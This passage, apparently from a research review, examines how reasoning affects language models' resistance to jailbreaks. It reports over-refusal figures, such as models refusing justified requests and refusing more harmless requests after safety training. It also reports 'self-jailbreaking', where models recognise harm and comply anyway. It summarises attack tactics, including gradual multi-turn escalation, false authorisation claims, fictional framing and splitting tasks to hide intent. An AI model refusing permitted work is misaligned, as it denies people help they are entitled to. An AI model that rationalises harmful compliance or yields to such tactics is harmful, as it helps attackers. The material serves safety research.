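| ERR | 1 | 14 | 27 | 60 | 56 |
| ERR, trained on whole conversations | 0 | 4 | 3 | 19 | 51 |

RATIONAL stopped nearly all the dilemmas, but the model also refused far more harmless requests than before, with rates ranging from 25% on XSTest to 88% on FalseReject. ERR trained on whole conversations did much better. It blocked every dilemma and refused fewer harmless requests than the original model, although the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by 10 points. The results were less favourable for Mistral-7B. The same training cut the dilemmas' success rate from 44% to 0%, but refusals on FalseReject rose from 11% to 22% and the score on a programming test fell from 66% to 53%.

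These near-zero rates may be too optimistic because the training examples came from the same kind of dilemma as the test. One of the paper's two lists of sources for its training requests also includes StrongREJECT, which supplied the test requests. But ERR also blocked other kinds of jailbreak, including the single logical appeals, whose success rate fell from 20% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B.

ERR is decent evidence that a model can discuss an ethical dilemma without giving harmful help. It doesn't show that explicit reasoning makes the model safer, because the classifier and the new examples of safe answers could account for much of the improvement.

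### When the moral reason is a good one

A model that weighs moral arguments properly should accept good ones as well as reject bad ones. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested this with 1,290 invented requests for help getting around a rule. In most, the user had a good reason, for example that the rule was plainly unjust or that the body imposing it had no authority to do so. The rest involved fair rules and served as controls.

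Models were more likely to help when there was a good reason, but they still usually refused. Across 18 model configurations, they helped in 24.6% of the cases with a good reason and 4.2% of the controls. They refused 59.6% of the time even when a helpful answer required no dangerous knowledge.

According to the judge, models discussed whether the rule should be followed in 57.5% of cases where the user had a good reason. Human reviewers found that the judge overcounted these discussions, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, models often considered the user's reason and refused anyway.

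GPT-5.4 helped in 9.7% of these cases with reasoning on and 9.9% with it off, so reasoning evidently didn't make this model more willing to act on a good argument. That counts against the idea that reasoning generally makes models more open to moral arguments, although the result covers one model family and requests milder than those in most jailbreak studies. Grok-4 helped far more often, in 58.0% of the cases with a good reason, but it also helped in 33.5% of the controls.

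### Self-jailbreaking

A reasoning model can also produce its own justification for complying. Yong and Bach use the term "self-jailbreaking" for cases where a model reasons its way past its safety training even though the user has not tried to persuade or deceive it. They tested nine open reasoning models on plain harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The models they were built from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After further training, mostly on mathematics, science or code, the rate rose to between 60% and 95%.

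The scoring was strict, since an answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail, but the increase is still very large. Self-jailbreaking appeared in the chain of thought for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so other causes must explain the rest.

The models could still recognise harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of them unsafe when asked to classify them. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the models recognised the harm in their chain of thought. None of the most common excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", appeared in the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1, one of the model families.

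Yong and Bach identified six main types of justification. They measured how each changed two signals in the internal state of s1.1-7B, one associated with compliance and one with the perceived harmfulness of a request. The units have no everyday meaning, but the changes can be compared by direction and relative size.

| Type | What the model supposes | Compliance signal | Perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
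| Benign intent | The user has an innocent purpose, such as testing security | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Hypothetical situation | Nobody will act on the answer | +4.4 | −3.5 |
| Positive rationalisation | Complying could do some good | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Legal speculation | The act may be legal in some cases | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| Educational purposes | The user wants to learn about the topic | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Fictional scenario | The answer is for a story | +2.9 | −3.0 |

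Only positive rationalisation resembles a moral argument. In the others, the model mostly supplies convenient facts about the user or the request, much as a persuasive user would.

To check that the excuses caused these changes, the researchers took 102 self-jailbreaking cases and had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse until the excuse was gone. The signals then barely changed. In another test, they strengthened the harmfulness signal just after an excuse, and the model refused more often. Together, these results are good evidence that the excuses affect the answer.

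The justifications a model gives itself explain only part of its compliance, however. After reading the request but before writing any reasoning, s1.1-7B already had a much higher compliance signal than its parent model. The extra training had therefore made it more compliant by that point.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. The study used 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, so some of the excuses may have come from the prompts rather than the models. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, the model had first recognised the risk, and for DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%.

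In 57% to 59% of these cases, depending on the model, the reasoning relied on adding a warning to make the answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the user's intent as innocent. Faulty logic accounted for only 2% to 5%. Bad reasoning about ethics therefore seems to be a smaller problem than a strong tendency to answer.

### A small amount of safety reasoning

Remedying self-jailbreaking took little additional training data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B after adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to its 1,000 reasoning examples. Its rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on science and mathematics tests. The same addition lowered the rate for a Llama model from 81.7% to 8.1%.

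About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still contained an excuse in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway. An excuse alone is therefore not enough to produce a harmful answer, and its effect depends on how inclined the model already is to comply. So a reasoning model's safety training may matter more than whether it deliberates.

### What an outside argument adds

When a model already talks itself into complying, a user's argument can add little. The original s1.1-7B gave harmful answers to 80.2% of plain requests, so persuasion could raise that rate by at most 19.8 percentage points. Yong and Bach tried three standard jailbreaks on it, none of them a moral argument, and the rate rose to 85–92%. On the retrained version, the same jailbreaks raised the rate from 4.9% to 14–17%. The increases in percentage points are similar, but the retrained model's rate roughly tripled.

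The excuses s1.1-7B wrote for itself also worked as jailbreaks when given to its non-reasoning parent model and to models from other families. A model evidently doesn't need a chain of thought to be swayed by such an excuse, though it may need one to produce it. *Self-Persuasion* reports that prompting models to write their own justifications is also an effective jailbreak.

Outside arguments can raise the rate of harmful answers more in reasoning models that refuse most plain requests. In Chua and colleagues' appendix, ethical dilemmas raised the rate from 3% to 46% for Qwen3-32B and from 6% to 32% for DeepSeek-R1. These models seldom produced a sufficient justification on their own, so something in the conversation must have contributed, whether the moral argument or just several rounds of pressure.

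## Persuasion over several turns

A turn is one user message and the model's reply. Before each reply, the model reads the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers.

A model's earlier answers can work as commitments. Meincke and colleagues found that a model complied 83% of the time when it had first helped with a milder request, compared with 47% without that step. Anthropic relies on the same tendency when it stress-tests Claude Opus 4.6 by having it continue real mental-health conversations in which earlier replies were poor. Anthropic says the model takes those replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to change course.

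Context accumulates as well. If a model accepts in the second turn that the user works for a network's owner, a harmful request in the fifth turn may look like the next small step in an ordinary job. The user can also respond to each refusal, and when the model explains why it refused, the user learns which objection to answer next.

However, extra turns also give an attacker more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks multi-turn jailbreaks into their components, points out that one method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget.

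### Escalation and repetition

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026, *SoK*) tested whether gradual escalation works better than repeated asking. They put the same harmful requests to four models in three ways. In the direct version, they made the request once. In the repeated version, they reworded it slightly after each refusal, up to a fixed number of attempts. In the escalating version, they began with safe, related topics and moved to more sensitive ones before making the request. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

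| Approach | Llama-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 34 | 43 | 12 | 5 |
| Repeated | 37 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| Escalating | 96 | 82 | 71 | 44 |

Repetition added 2 to 6 percentage points to the direct rate, while escalation added 39 to 62, so the number of messages alone evidently can't explain the result. But repeating a refused request also fills the conversation with refusals, while escalating slowly fills it with helpful answers. If models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies, repetition would make them more likely to keep refusing. The gap could therefore come from the model's own answers as much as from the order of the user's requests.

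A second experiment in the same paper partly addresses this. Seven older models answered a series of less harmful questions before the main request. The attack success rate averaged 89% when the questions grew steadily more harmful, 77% when they all stayed mild, and 60% when their order was random. The benefit of escalation varied by model. On two models, mild questions worked exactly as well, but on Llama-3 their success rate was 46%, compared with 82% for escalating questions.

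None of the models in these two experiments was trained to reason.

### Thinking again at every turn

A reasoning model can write a new chain of thought at each turn, which gives it a chance to reconsider the conversation as a whole. Suppose a model's chance of giving in rises over five turns from 2% to 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, as earlier answers and accepted claims accumulate. Its chance of giving in at least once is

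1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 60%

If fresh deliberation kept the chance at 2% in every turn, the total would be only about 10%.

Models sometimes recognise the build-up. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, Claude Opus 4.6 often named tactics such as incremental escalation and reframing. In one conversation about weapons, it listed how the requests had shifted and told the user that "each step feels reasonable on its own, but the direction is clear". The model wrote this in its answer, so the example doesn't show that it needed a chain of thought to notice the pattern.

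A reasoning model could also keep building on a false claim it has already accepted. Each new chain of thought starts from the conversation so far, so a model that believed the claim in the second turn may reason from it in the fifth without examining it again. If the software deletes earlier chains of thought between turns, the model can see that it helped but not what doubts it had. Li, Krishnan and Padman pushed nine reasoning models to abandon correct answers. They found that a confidence-based defence failed, and they attribute this to overconfidence caused by long reasoning. Similar overconfidence might make a model less likely to give up a false premise.

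The model thinks afresh at each turn and may reason differently from the last, so each turn also gives the attacker another chance. Even a small, constant risk per turn adds up over a long conversation, as it does over repeated attempts.

Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, always has thinking enabled, but build-up over several turns still affected it. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing the user's intent, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They also judged it somewhat more open than Claude Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate. These problems were not pervasive, and the model still refused the most harmful steps.

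A model can reason only about the information it has. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, reported 11 possible breaches of Fable 5.1's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. In 10 of them, the testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without showing the model the target or the overall objective. The safeguards blocked requests that did state the objective. In those 10 cases, the testers hid the harmful purpose rather than persuading the model to accept it, so closer attention to their reasons would not have helped much.

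### Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) reports one of the largest differences in attack success between a reasoning model and a closely related model without trained reasoning. Young ran an automated multi-turn attack on ten models, using 100 harmful requests for each. The attacking model kept several conversations going at once and changed its approach when the target refused. It used persuasion, including false claims of authorisation and research purposes, but also fiction and instructions not to refuse. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and 42% of requests to its reasoning counterpart, Kimi K2 Thinking.

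Young says that this comparison isolates "inference mode", meaning whether the model thinks before it answers, because the two models have the same architecture, size and training data. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* page lists Kimi-K2-Base as the starting point for K2 Thinking, so the two models share a base, but Moonshot AI then trained each one separately. That later training could have included different examples of refusal. Google Cloud's *Kimi K2 Thinking* page mentions another difference, which is that K2 Thinking was also trained to run with less precise numbers.

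A gap of 55 points on 100 requests is much too large to be due to chance, but either the chain of thought or the separate training could have caused it. The successor, Kimi K2.5, would allow a better test because, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* page, it has both an instant and a thinking mode.

Young's other results also make the role of reasoning less clear. The table shows the six models that resisted at least 3% of the requests. The other four, none labelled as reasoning models, complied with 99% or 100%. The last column gives the number of successes per message sent to the model, including messages in abandoned conversations.

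| Model | Labelled as reasoning | Attack success rate (%) | Messages sent | Successes per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | No | 97 | 1,269 | 76 |
| Cogito 2.1 | Yes | 96 | 3,318 | 29 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | No | 78 | 8,038 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | No | 73 | 7,974 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2 | No | 55 | 4,260 | 13 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | 42 | 2,804 | 15 |

Attacks succeeded almost as often on Cogito 2.1, which is labelled a reasoning model, as on Kimi K2. The two GPT-OSS models lack that label but are also reasoning models, with low, medium and high effort settings, as *Strong but Brittle* (2025) describes. Young doesn't report which setting he used. With their labels corrected, at least three of the four most resistant models are reasoning models, which makes the overall pattern more favourable to reasoning. But attack success rates on reasoning models still range from 42% to 96%,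 so training a model to reason is not enough to protect it.

The models also received different numbers of attack messages. The attack on a request stopped at the first success, so a more resistant model should normally receive more messages. But K2 Thinking, which resisted the most requests, received about 2,800, while each GPT-OSS model received about 8,000. A longer attack might have raised the 42% success rate against K2 Thinking. Per message, K2 Thinking gave in slightly more often than the GPT-OSS models and about a fifth as often as Kimi K2. This measure is rough because some requests are harder than others and the attacker adapts as it goes.

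The experiment also contains less multi-turn persuasion than its design suggests. Conversations retained for Kimi K2 lasted 1.6 turns on average, so the model usually complied after one or two messages. Young reports an average of 17.2 turns for K2 Thinking, but he limited each conversation to five turns, so that figure must combine several conversations. Much of the gap between the two models therefore arose before commitments or accepted claims could accumulate.

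### When the attacker is also the judge

DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and served as the main judge. Its scores determined which conversations continued and when the attack stopped. If the judge mistook a harmless answer for a harmful one, the attack ended and the request counted as a success. Using these scores to choose which conversations to continue could also favour those the judge overrates, even if the answers are not especially harmful.

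Young had a second model, Llama-Guard-3, judge a random sample of 500 conversations. The two judges agreed on 78.8% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score between the two judges, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama-Guard-3, was 0.537, a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. DeepSeek V3.1 alone classified 74 conversations as harmful and Llama-Guard-3 alone classified 32, so DeepSeek V3.1 counted 42 more harmful conversations, or 8.4% of the sample. This bias would inflate the attack success rates, although Young calls it conservative.

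Judge errors probably don't explain the whole difference between the Kimi models. For that, the judge would have to be wrong about 55 more requests for one model than for the other. But Young doesn't report how often the two judges agreed for each model, so the true difference could be well above or below 55 points. Llama-Guard-3 also makes mistakes, and a sample of human judgments would have helped show which judge was more accurate.

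### Multi-turn results in system cards

System cards are the safety documents that developers publish with new models. The cards for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant all include multi-turn tests, but none compares the same model with thinking on and off in those tests or separates persuasion from other multi-turn methods.

In Anthropic's multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1, which always has thinking enabled, responded appropriately throughout 60% of conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. Claude Opus 5 did so in 69%, with a margin of 9 points, but its figure combines results with thinking on and off, as Anthropic does for models that offer both settings. The difference is well within the uncertainty, and the tests also grade how supportive a model is, so a failure isn't necessarily a jailbreak. Adding the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer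 website, which remind the model how to behave, raised the rates to 94% for Fable 5.1 and 90% for Opus 5, a much larger change than the difference between the two models.

OpenAI publishes results for its thinking models in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and for its faster instant models in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Both cards include results on a set of difficult conversations based on real use, which OpenAI described in the GPT-5 system card as "highly multiturn". The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in the two categories closest to the requests in jailbreak studies.

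| Generation | Violent wrongdoing, instant | Violent wrongdoing, thinking | Non-violent wrongdoing, instant | Non-violent wrongdoing, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 4.5 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

The thinking models did better in all six comparisons. In another set of tests, simulated users adapted to the model's replies in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The instant models did better in six of those nine comparisons across the same three generations. For example, GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable replies 97.6% of the time on emotional reliance, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

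These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the instant and thinking models are separate products whose training may differ. OpenAI also deploys the newest instant model, GPT-5.5 Instant, at low reasoning effort, so the GPT-5.5 comparison has no non-reasoning baseline.

OpenAI's simulated-user scores also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts acceptable messages and Anthropic counts conversations that are acceptable throughout. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 93.7% on self-harm. If failures were independent, only about 52% of ten-reply conversations would have none. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make that share higher.

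OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test is closer to the persuasion studies because its attackers probe, adapt and escalate. OpenAI charts the model's worst-case rate of successful defence. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive" and is still revising the test. When attackers can make many attempts, both the model and the automatic grader have to withstand every one, so a grading error can look like a failure of the model.

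## Comparing models with and without thinking

A comparison is most informative about the effect of thinking when little else differs. Switching thinking on and off in one model keeps the weights the same, but it also switches between two ways of answering that the model was trained to use. Changing how long the model thinks keeps the weights the same and avoids that switch. Comparing separately trained models leaves the most other differences.

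### Thinking switched on and off

In *The Cost of Thinking*, Fan Yang (2026) ran four automated jailbreaks on four small Qwen3 models, with thinking off and then on. The harmful requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench (520 requests) and HarmBench (400). An output counted as harmful only if three language models all judged it harmful.

One of the jailbreaks, AutoDAN, uses automated search to evolve readable prompts. On AdvBench, turning thinking on raised its success rate from 22.9% to 40.2% on Qwen3-8B and from 49.2% to 70.8% on Qwen3-4B. An optimised-suffix attack also succeeded more often against all four models when they were thinking. The main exception was an attack that shows the model an example of a harmful request being granted. On Qwen3-1.7B, its success rate fell from 75.6% to 55.2% with thinking on. It also fell on HarmBench, from 62.5% to 55.5%, so the exception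 is probably real.

AutoDAN's success rates on HarmBench are within 0.1 points of those on AdvBench for every model and mode, although the two collections contain different requests. Separate tests would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the HarmBench figures do not independently confirm the AdvBench results.

None of the four attacks was a persuasion jailbreak. AutoDAN comes closest because it uses ordinary language, but the paper's example asks for a fictional character's words and gives the model no reason to comply. The results therefore show how thinking affects Qwen3's refusals in general, and are only indirect evidence about persuasion.

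Two other studies used the Qwen3 switch. *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, by Mao and colleagues, compared the two modes on the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used the same settings for both modes at each model size. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers with thinking off and then on.

| Qwen3 size | Yang, AutoDAN on AdvBench | *Evaluation and Restoration* | Mao and colleagues |
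|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 82.9 → 97.1 | 47.1 → 52.8 | not tested |
| 1.7B | 91.9 → 98.1 | 31.7 → 40.8 | not tested |
| 4B | 49.2 → 70.8 | 16.4 → 18.9 | not tested |
| 8B | 22.9 → 40.2 | 18.3 → 20.0 | 35.4 → 41.4 |
| 14B | not tested | not tested | 32.3 → 35.6 |
| 32B | not tested | not tested | 30.9 → 41.5 |

Thinking raised the rate in all eleven comparisons. The increases in the second and third columns of results are 2 to 11 points, much smaller than Yang's. The 8B result in *Evaluation and Restoration* falls just short of statistical significance.

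Part of the difference may come from what the judges read. The instructions for Yang's judges include an example in which the "answer" contains the chain of thought, so the judges apparently scored the whole output. A model that considers harmful details and then refuses could therefore count as a failure. In *Evaluation and Restoration*, thinking raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. When unsafe content in the chain of thought also counted, the increase was 5.2 to 13.4 points.

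*SafeRBench* (2025) used the same switch and found a less regular pattern. Thinking made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier, the middle sizes safer, and the largest, with 235 billion parameters, riskier. The improvement at middle sizes conflicts with Mao and colleagues' results for the 8B to 32B models. The two studies used different prompts and measures of risk, and the effect of thinking may well depend on both.

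### What the models wrote while thinking

Yang searched the harmful outputs for recurring phrases. About a third mentioned educational purposes, one of the six excuses that Yong and Bach found in self-jailbreaking models. About 80% contained a phrase associated with refusal, and Yang concludes that the models usually detected that the request was harmful and answered anyway.

The 80% figure is weak evidence that models recognise harm before complying, because Yang's list of phrases includes "is not", "never" and "it must", which appear in almost any long text. Yong and Bach's classification tests and Mao and colleagues' analysis of chains of thought are better evidence.

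Harmful outputs also tended to have longer chains of thought, but this doesn't show that longer thinking causes compliance. Complying takes more planning than refusing, so compliance could itself lengthen the chain of thought.

Yang's defence inserts text that the model treats as the start of its own thinking, committing it to check whether the request is safe and to refuse at once if it isn't. With thinking on, this cut AutoDAN's success rate on AdvBench from 40.2% to 0% on Qwen3-8B and from 70.8% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. A plain instruction to give a safe answer left the rates at 21.5% and 33.5% respectively. The defence was much less effective on the smaller models, where the attack still succeeded 73.0% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B and 97.0% on Qwen3-0.6B.

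A search for phrases such as "I need to check if this content is safe" found them in none of the Qwen3 models' chains of thought before the intervention and in 69% afterwards. The search was biased towards the wording of the inserted text, so it could have missed safety checks that the models phrased differently. Even so, the result fits Petty and Cacioppo's distinction between effort and elaboration. The models were thinking at length, but apparently seldom about whether to comply, and the larger ones refused once the intervention directed their thinking to that question. Yang tested the defence only on harmful requests, so it's unclear whether it also makes the models refuse many harmless ones.

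### Other models, and what the switch changes

Almost all of this evidence comes from one family of models. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) covers more of them, using 96 new jailbreak prompts based on tactics that real users had tried. Four of its models could run with thinking on or off:

| Model | Thinking off (%) | Thinking on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0 | 33.3 |
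| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, original release | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 96 prompts, the standard error of these differences is about 7 points, so only Gemini's fall of 42 points is clearly more than chance. It is also larger than any increase in the Qwen3 table. But on 120 plain harmful requests, thinking raised the same Gemini model's rate of harmful answers from 18.3% to 32.5%. Thinking evidently helped it with something specific to the jailbreak prompts, since it didn't make the model more cautious overall.

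In other models, differences between answers with and without thinking often reflect a change in overall caution. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared four models' answers with and without thinking, on both harmful and harmless requests. The models made the same decision either way on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more inclined to comply, and GPT-OSS-20B more inclined to refuse. No model consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Testing only harmful requests would make thinking look protective in GPT-OSS-20B, though it only made the model stricter overall.

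The switch also doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on competition mathematics problems with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with thinking on. Some of the "non-thinking" answers in these studies may therefore include deliberation, which would make the measured effect of thinking too small. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) points out that the switch can also change the model's output format, how it allocates tokens and when it stops.

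Training is a more serious complication, because a separate stage taught Qwen3 to answer without thinking. If the training examples for the two modes contained different refusals, the model could be safer in one mode for reasons unrelated to deliberation. Using the same weights for both modes rules out differences between models, but not differences in how each mode was trained.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), the closest test of a persuasive cue with thinking on and off, studied belief rather than harmful answers. It measured how much more models relied on a source that no other source supported when that source was presented plausibly. The increase was slightly larger with thinking on than with it off in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.53 vs. 0.48) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.50 vs. 0.48), slightly smaller in Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.33 vs. 0.35), and about twice as large in Qwen3-32B (0.24 vs. 0.11).

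With and without thinking, the models also relied on sources with impossible statistics almost exactly as much as on sources with valid ones. A careful reader could have caught these errors without outside information, much like the fallacies that deliberation should help most with. The result counts against the idea that a chain of thought automatically makes a model less dependent on cues, though trusting a dubious source is very different from granting a harmful request.

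### Longer thinking in the same model

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) varied the reasoning effort requested from o1-preview and o1-mini instead of turning thinking off, and attacked the models at each level. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks or warn them beforehand.

Many of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. In one set, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore everything inside a marked passage, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. The attack worked more often when the attacker supplied more examples of wrong answers, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model thought longer. The success rate also fell towards zero with longer thinking in most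 settings where the attacker planted instructions on a web page the model was reading.

Longer thinking also helped against known jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 harmful requests with 35 jailbreaks from StrongREJECT and other sources, then averaged the scores of the worst tenth of responses to each request. Safety by this measure rose almost steadily with thinking time.

Longer thinking did not protect the model when an AI attacker could rewrite the request. The attacker had up to 25 attempts per request and learned from each failure, but it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model thought. It usually began by removing the sign of malicious intent, which left a question that the model's policy might allow. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the result to a mismatch between the grader and the policy, not to a failure of robustness. The grader compared each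 answer with the original harmful request, while the policy applied to the rewritten one.

This explanation is plausible because the same information can serve good and bad purposes, and even human judges often disagreed about such answers. But it does not show how many of the answers would have really helped someone with the original aim.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the problem to a judge applying a law. More time can help the judge apply a clear law correctly, but it won't fix a law with loopholes. They say a model needs to separate instructions from other text, have a policy to follow, know that policy, and apply it to the case, and that longer thinking helps only with the last of these.

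Many persuasion jailbreaks exploit loopholes in the policy. For example, a user might claim to own a network because that changes what the policy permits. A fallacious argument for breaking a clear rule more closely resembles the tasks where attack success fell towards zero.

A test with human attackers is closer to real persuasion, because they could use any approach. Forty testers tried to break o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. They then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

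| Level of thinking | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

The testers needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success at the highest level, about twice the 11.0 they needed at the lowest. These averages are imprecise because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of working, the standard error of each average would be about 22% of its value. The difference between the highest and lowest levels would then be about two standard errors, and the three middle levels would be indistinguishable.

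The results for prompts from other levels probably exaggerate the benefit of thinking. The prompts tried at level 1 had all succeeded against levels 2 to 5, while those tried at level 5 included the ones that only had to beat level 1. If the prompts tried at the lowest level were stronger than those tried at the highest, the success rate would show some decline even if thinking time made no difference.

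Within every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of responses with the most thinking than on typical ones. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops then. Yang found the same association between long chains of thought and harmful outputs, but here it appeared in models that usually became safer when the experimenters asked for more thinking. How long a model thinks on its own is therefore a poor guide to what extra thinking does. Attackers can also influence that length, since the team found a prompt that made o1-mini think less and made attacks succeed more often.

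### Follow-ups on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models. They set chain-of-thought budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. The software cut a model off at the budget and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

The results again depended on whether the rule was clear. When told to ignore instructions in a document, QwQ-32B did so about 35% of the time with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Refusal rates on plain harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at around 70% at every budget. Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to settle.

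Even their smallest budget allowed some thinking. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) shortened the chain of thought from 1,024 tokens to nothing in three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. On StrongREJECT requests, the attack success rate fell steadily as the chain got shorter. On WildJailbreak prompts, it stayed high from 1,024 tokens down to 32 and dropped only when almost no chain was left. In both cases, it was lowest with no chain.

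The WildJailbreak result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' flat line, because both suggest that the length of the chain matters little beyond the first few dozen tokens. Having a chain at all matters more. But DeepSeek trained R1 to always think, so working without a chain is unfamiliar to it, and refusing more often in that situation may not reflect better judgment.

Extra thinking helped more when a model had to work out that a request was harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful aim through a prompt so that no single part revealed it. Without filler text, the share of safe responses from a GPT-OSS model rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. The gain was largest for the aims that took the most steps to reconstruct. Persuasion jailbreaks usually differ because the request is visible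 and the user gives the model a reason to think it acceptable.

The protection from extra thinking also seems to depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra thinking adds the most protection to models that were already robust. That would explain why o1, which had learned OpenAI's policies in training, became more resistant to standard jailbreaks, while open models with less safety training improved little on harmful requests. If so, a chain of thought strengthens a model's existing ability to follow a rule but can't make up for the lack of that ability.

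### Pairs trained separately

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning counterparts, using 35 sets of attack prompts from an open-source testing tool. The average attack success rate was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the others.

This average is a poor measure of persuasion. Four of the probes tried to get the model to output code that could run in a reader's web browser, and the reasoning models did far better on these, at 4% compared with 33% for the non-reasoning models. Without those four, both groups average about 47% if each probe counts equally. The table shows results overall and for two kinds of jailbreak, with the non-reasoning model's number first in each cell.

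| Pair | Automatically rewritten prompts (%) | Role-play jailbreaks (%) | All probes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 → 81.5 | 26.0 → 26.2 | 39.1 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, QwQ-32B | 40.7 → 81.5 | 26.1 → 31.3 | 38.8 → 39.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-Nemotron-49B | 48.1 → 25.9 | 59.6 → 65.9 | 58.6 → 53.5 |

The most dramatic results are in the column for rewritten prompts, where the reasoning model did much worse in two pairs and better in the third. These percentages come from very few outputs. They match 1 and 22 successes out of 27 for DeepSeek, 11 and 22 for Qwen, and 13 and 7 for Llama. The standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent outputs, is

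√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

For Llama, the standard error is 12.8 points and the 95% interval runs from a fall of 47 points to a rise of 3, so the result could be due to chance. DeepSeek's rise of 78 points is more than nine times its standard error, and Qwen's rise of 41 points is more than three times its standard error.

The true uncertainty is probably larger. Krishna and colleagues sampled each probe three times, so the 27 outputs may be three answers to each of nine prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. If the effective sample size were nine, Qwen's rise would be borderline significant, but DeepSeek's would still be about five standard errors.

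The difference between the two DeepSeek models is therefore real, but several things besides deliberation could have caused it. They are the best match of the three pairs because they share a base model, are the same size and came out about a month apart, but DeepSeek trained them differently after that base. The Qwen pair compares a specialist coding model with a general reasoning model. Meta made the non-reasoning Llama model, while NVIDIA made the reasoning one, which has 49 billion parameters instead of 70 billion and came out three months later. The Llama pair is the only one in which a different company did the later training, and also the only one in which the reasoning model resisted the rewritten prompts better.

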